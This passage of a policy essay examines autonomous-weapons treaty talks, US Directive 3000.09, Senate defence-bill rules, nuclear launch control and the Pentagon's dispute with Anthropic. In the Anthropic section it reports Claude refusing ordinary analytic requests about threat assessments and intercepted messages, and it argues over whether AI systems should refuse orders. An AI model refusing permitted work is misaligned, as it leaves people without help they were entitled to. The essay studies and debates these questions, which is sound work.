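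The landmine treaty's history partly supports each side. More than 160 states joined, and most of them destroyed their stocks, although the United States, Russia and China never signed. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian invasion. A treaty among willing states can change what armies own, but some members may leave if they feel threatened by a country outside it.

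Consensus also has a drawback, since opponents can weaken a text for years and then refuse to ratify it. The strongest argument for waiting until 2028 is that the experts might produce an instrument that at least some of the major military powers would accept. If they recommend a non-binding document, the 70 parties will have little reason left to stay.

### What these texts would not stop

The talks have dealt mainly with whether armies can use autonomous weapons without breaking the law of war. The refusal argument also concerns rulers who use force against their own citizens, a subject the texts barely cover.

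The convention's scope is the first obstacle. Since an amendment in 2001, the convention has covered civil wars as well as wars between states, for the parties that accept the amendment. It excludes riots and other internal disturbances. The convention would therefore apply if a government used autonomous drones against an organised rebel army on its own territory. It would probably not have applied in Leipzig in 1989 or outside South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, because neither was an armed conflict.

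The September draft referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL", meaning humanitarian law. Docherty welcomed this wording because it could include human rights law, which governs the police. The final version dropped the broader wording, and the mandate for 2027 and 2028 is also about humanitarian law. States know about this gap in policing. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the ICRC's president asked them to consider the risks of autonomous weapons in law enforcement. The UN Human Rights Committee has already rejected the use of lethal autonomous weapons at assemblies, but its comment interprets a different treaty and the experts did not build on it.

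A limit on what armies may own would help at home even if written for war, because a ruler cannot turn robots on a crowd if his army never bought them. The deleted paragraph on manufacturing therefore mattered more than it may have seemed, although it covered only weapons that could not be used lawfully. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would go much further. But governments sometimes allow their police to use weapons that they forbid their soldiers. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for riot control at home. Unless a treaty on autonomous weapons explicitly covered the police, an interior ministry could buy the weapons the army had given up.

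The definition also fits the refusal argument poorly, because it covers machines that choose targets, while the argument is about machines that obey. If a president orders a drone to kill a named opponent, a person has chosen the target, so by In den Bosch's explanation the drone apparently falls outside the definition. The killing would still be murder under other law, but the rules on autonomous weapons would not require anyone except the president to agree to it.

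The provisions on command also do not address whom a weapon obeys. A rule that only a person may change a weapon's mission still allows a ruler to change it, and a chain of human command could consist of the ruler and one loyal officer. In the law of war, responsible command has traditionally meant that a superior controls his subordinates and answers for what they do. Machines that never refuse an order would meet that standard better than soldiers do. A strict reading of the rule on changing missions might even count against a machine built to refuse orders, if refusing amounted to changing the mission its commander had set. Designers could probably avoid this problem by having people write the limits in advance, as Arkin's laboratory did with the ethical governor.

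The texts support the argument more strongly in war. A commander who must limit a weapon's targets, area and duration has to think about what it may do, and has a chance to refuse to use it. If a person must be able to deactivate the weapon, someone can also stop an attack that has begun. But the chair and the campaigners describe no provision that protects a person who uses that power, or that requires more than one person to have it. Whether the power restrains anyone depends on how much time, information and freedom to disagree the army gives the people who hold it.

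These gaps strengthen the case for a separate treaty negotiated through the General Assembly, which could cover policing and human rights law from the start. It would also depend less on the major military powers. Keeping police human gives foreign armies no advantage, so a group of democracies could ban armed autonomous machines from their own policing without waiting for Russia. The most repressive governments would not join. In countries that did, a future leader who wanted such machines would first have to break the treaty or openly withdraw from it, which would give courts, legislators and soldiers some warning.

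## United States rules and the dispute with Anthropic

In November the United States proposed five more years of talks on a non-binding text, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*. It already has a national policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive applies to the armed forces but not to the police or the Department of Homeland Security, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

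### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive requires developers to design weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the setting, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A captain who turns on her ship's missile defences for an hour has exercised judgment in this way, even though she does not approve the individual shots.

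The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, and it bans no type of autonomous weapon, even one that targets people. It relies on testing and on limits people set beforehand. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

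This standard can make commanders careful while leaving very few people able to refuse. Suppose a colonel wants to send 100 drones against enemy vehicles in a valley where refugees are also on the road. If 25 operators each had to choose targets for four drones, 25 people would see the refugees' cars and could refuse to attack. Under the directive, the colonel could study the valley, set the limits and release all 100 drones herself, without anyone else having to agree.

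### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces can use them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check the weapon's design, tests and safeguards, and whether lawyers have reviewed it.

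These officials could stop a dangerous weapon, but they approve a type of weapon, not a particular attack, and they may have left office years before anyone uses it. If they approve a drone for use against enemy tanks, they have no say over a later president who sends it somewhere else.

Several kinds of weapon do not need this review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This group includes homing missiles and, presumably, drones with target lock. Another exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of unmanned vehicles. Jammers and other non-lethal systems that affect only equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior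 review, but not the legal one, when there is an urgent military need.

The exemption for ship defences deals with the objection that people are too slow to stop a salvo of missiles. The limits of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons are harder to enforce, because these weapons may differ from autonomous ones only in their software. An army could buy 10,000 drones with target lock and later install an update that lets them choose trucks to attack on their own. The update should lead to a review, but that will happen only if officials recognise that it has made the drones autonomous.

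Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions. A Pentagon official said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating, but the department had apparently not published a revision by early December. Congress may require a revision, since the House of Representatives' defence bill calls for updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

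### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also write limits on these weapons into law, including the appropriate-judgment standard and the senior review, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish them alone.

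The draft also says that human judgment requires people to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails, with enough data to do so. This improves on the directive's vague wording, and a soldier with a working stop button can refuse to let an attack continue. But the rule requires only one soldier with a button, and his commander can give it to someone else.

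Systems must also be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. This phrase is clearer about who is accountable for an attack than about who can prevent one. A lieutenant supervising 50 drones could be responsible for all of them on paper but able to watch only three, which would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone. The data requirement would help her only if the Pentagon also limited how many drones she supervises.

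The draft would require systems to record the data and logic they used to select targets. After a strike on a bus, investigators could then find out whether the software had mistaken it for a missile launcher or an officer had told the software to attack anything on that road. The records would come too late for the passengers, but they could deter an officer from giving such an order, as long as someone outside his chain of command can read them.

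A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful, because they would show how often people catch a machine's errors.

Much of this depends on testing. The draft puts the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

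Besides its provisions on weapons, the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A ruler who wants to crush his opponents needs to find them first, so this ban could restrain him even if he never deployed an armed robot.

### The rival bills

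The committee's text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. It also takes a good deal from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, including the phrase in the title. Kelly's bill requires fail-safes, ways to intervene, and information about how a system reached its decisions, but some of these duties apply only "when appropriate given system design". That exception is sensible for a missile that flies for eight seconds, but a manufacturer could also design a weapon that nobody can stop and then argue that the design makes a stop button inappropriate.

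Three other Democrats offered bills. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* sets design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it would cover the homing missiles and target-lock drones that do not go through the Pentagon's senior review. Kirsten Gillibrand's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* would forbid using AI to target nuclear weapons. The committee's draft has no such ban. The Arms Control Association reports that Elissa Slotkin's bill and the other two have more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee's draft.

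Slotkin and Kelly both appeared in the November 2025 video that reminded troops to refuse illegal orders. But none of the protections in their bills or the committee's draft covers a soldier who uses the stop button against her commander's wishes.

The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Some form of incident reporting therefore has a better chance of becoming law than proposals that appear only in the Senate draft. The Senate never debated that draft because a vote to begin debate failed in July. Committee staff from the two chambers negotiated a compromise instead.

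By early December Congress had not released the final text, so it was unclear which of the AI rules had survived. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text might appear within days. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass the final text by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee. Reed co-wrote the Senate's AI rules, and as committee leader he could write the next version from a much stronger position.

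### Nuclear launch

The firmest US commitment to human control concerns nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration said that a human would remain in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. On 16 November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the statement was one sentence long and not binding, and neither side offered a way to check the other's systems.

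The Senate draft would turn the promise into a legal ban on using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, sought such a ban in 2023.

A ban on machines making decisions would protect the President's place in the chain of command more clearly than anyone else's. In the United States, he alone can order a nuclear attack. Officers confirm that the order comes from him, and crews in underground control centres or submarines launch the missiles. Software that checked the President's code and fired the missiles would replace everyone who could refuse him, without making any decision itself.

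The Air Force has not encouraged those crews to see themselves as a check on launch orders. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led the country's nuclear forces, told senators that officers could refuse an illegal nuclear order. When asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly.

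Even so, the crews do some good if a president doubts that all of them would obey an unprovoked order to destroy a city. Keeping them has little downside, since they already exist and the country can retaliate from submarines that would survive a first attack. A law meant to keep refusal possible would allow only people to carry out a launch, as well as to order it. A defence act passed in December 2024 comes closer to this, because it states a policy of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

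Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting addresses a different risk, that a president could be the human in the loop and still have no time to question the options software had drawn up for him. If warned of incoming missiles, he might have only minutes to choose a response.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While Congress debated limits, the Pentagon reorganised itself to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech to officers at Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead it, and each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants plans for choosing a commander by early January and wants the command to be operating by October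 2027.

In 2026 the Pentagon sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). These numbers do not show how much the machines decide for themselves, since a one-way drone may only fly to coordinates a person typed in.

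For 2027 the administration requested about $55 billion for autonomous warfare, roughly 70 times the $782 million it spent on those deliveries. Most of this money may never arrive. The Russian news site Newsinfo reports that it depends on a separate budget bill that Republicans had hoped to pass before the November elections. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence from that bill, but the House's budget plan allowed $60 billion over ten years. By early December the bill seemed to have hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

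The command's future is also uncertain. The Senate draft would allow the command but not require it, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes weak support for including it in the final bill. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst quoted by Newsinfo, expects friction over its powers because "drone" can mean a $500 quadcopter or a $150 million reconnaissance aircraft.

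How the Pentagon divides those powers matters for the refusal argument. If the new command only trains crews and develops tactics, the regional commanders will still give the orders to attack, and a president will need the cooperation of as many generals as before. If it also controls most of the armed machines in operation, the president may need only one general, the concentration of control that Forethought warned against. The early plans seem closer to the first, safer arrangement, since a Pentagon spokesman said the services would keep key roles in building and running their forces, but no rule yet prevents a later secretary from concentrating control.

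### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it accept "all lawful use" instead.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. On weapons, it argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, an objection that better models could remove. On surveillance, it argued that AI could threaten Americans' privacy on a large scale, and a more capable model would make this worse.

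The Pentagon also had practical complaints. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the government, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. An analyst who needs to understand a terrorist's message about a bomb cannot use a model that refuses to process it. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov for more of this work, but kept its two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation increased officials' doubts about whether Claude would work when they needed it.

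In the last week of February 2026, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry. Amodei refused to drop the limits and replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

On 27 February, the day Trump ordered the strikes on Iran, he announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination four days later. The Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred its contractors from using them in Pentagon work, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

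### What rival companies accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the contract reflected similar principles, including a bar on mass domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberately using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

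OpenAI's limit on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's. The contract wording OpenAI published allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive, the clause could forbid even less.

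OpenAI's approach still has some merit, because it leaves the rules to the government while keeping the company's engineers involved enough to see problems and object. Anthropic kept its principle but lost the chance to influence how the Pentagon uses AI.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One is a military procurement statute that defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract did not fit this definition, and she set aside the designation made under that statute. She wrote that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government.

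The other law, passed in 2018, covers a wider range of conduct. It applies if "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" how the product is designed or works. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The company's lack of a bad motive did not matter, because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. The court also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, finding that the government had acted because the company refused its contract terms.

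Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems more natural for a supply-chain law, since a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it. But the majority had a point that a targeting program that stops working mid-battle does the same damage whether its supplier is hostile or honest.

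Both rulings were in effect that autumn, so Anthropic had won under one law but remained excluded under the other. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

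The decision could affect any company that tries to build a machine that refuses unlawful orders. Developers have to train or program such refusals into the machine, and the court called that manipulation. The secretary would still have to find that the refusals endangered national security, and a robot that refused only unlawful orders would never fail at a lawful task. But every such robot will make mistakes in practice, and the secretary is the first to judge whether his own orders are lawful, so a cautious supplier would leave the refusals out.

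### Who should set the limits

The government first argues that voters chose the President and Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, while nobody elected Amodei. A company that sells rifles does not choose which battles the army fights with them. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might discover during an operation that the firm supplying his maps disapproved of the target.

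This fear has a precedent. In September 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian warships, saying he did not want his company to be complicit in a major escalation. Right or wrong, one businessman had decided whether an ally's attack could go ahead. People who admire Anthropic's refusal should ask whether they would accept a company they distrust having the same power.

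Anthropic's defenders reply that a company is not governing when it declines to sell something. No law required Anthropic to supply autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was free to buy from others, as it did. The promise to make only "lawful" use of AI also protects people less than it seems to. American agencies can buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a file on almost everyone, a possibility the law does not yet address. If a use is legal only because nobody had imagined it, a company's refusal may give Congress time to consider it.

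Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the designation would discourage companies from adopting any safeguards, and that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A group aligned with Trump, which backed the Pentagon, pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

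The government has the better argument about what it must buy. If Anthropic will not sell the product the Pentagon wants, the Pentagon may end the contract, and it might reasonably keep Claude out of a contractor's targeting software too. Its case for barring a contractor from using Claude to check invoices is much weaker. A penalty that reaches so far beyond the disputed uses looks designed to make other companies accept the government's terms, and it was strange to use the law on supply-chain risk to settle a dispute over contract terms.

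Congress could settle much of the dispute. The Senate draft's ban on monitoring individuals in the United States resembles one of Anthropic's two limits, but its requirement of human judgment is looser than Anthropic's other limit. If Congress passed these rules, elected legislators would have set the limits, and they would apply to every supplier.

### Whether a company's refusal can replace a soldier's

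A soldier usually refuses a particular order, such as an order to fire on the people in front of him, whereas a company refuses whole categories of use months or years in advance. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would have applied equally to a massacre and to the defence of a besieged town. Once its model is running on a classified network, the company may never learn what the model has been used for, so it cannot refuse the rare order that is criminal.

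Companies are also easy to replace. If five companies can each supply the software, the government needs only one to agree, whereas any one of five officers passing an order down in turn can stop it. If each company has an independent 50% chance of refusing, all five will refuse only about 3% of the time.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, so the protest did not deprive the Pentagon of anything for long. Maven grew into the platform that the military uses today.

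A refusal can still help by causing delay. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which implies that its staff had come to depend on it. A government planning a slow crackdown could wait that long for a new supplier, but plotters with only one night could not. A contract clause would not stop those plotters, since they would already be breaking far more serious laws, but they would have to overcome any limits the company had trained into the model. Anthropic wants Claude to be one of the "many hands" that can refuse a power grab, and a refusal of that kind would be closer to a soldier's refusal than anything in the company's contract with the Pentagon is.

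The company's motives also differ from a soldier's. A company has investors, and a firm that refuses a contract this year may need the money next year. By refusing, it risks losing revenue rather than going to prison, as a soldier might. But it can hire lawyers, speak to the press and sue the government, as Anthropic did, and few lieutenants can do any of that. Anthropic's refusal also became public, so legislators and other companies could respond to it. Within four months, the Senate took up both of the uses Anthropic had refused.

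If several companies refused together, the government would find it harder to switch suppliers, but a handful of executives would hold a veto over national defense. A law could achieve the same effect more legitimately by requiring every supplier to build in the same few refusals, such as refusing to help suspend an election. The government could not evade the limit by changing suppliers, and no company would lose business by respecting it. The law would also have to exempt those refusals from the supply-chain statute, or a defense secretary could use that statute to exclude a company for complying with the new law.
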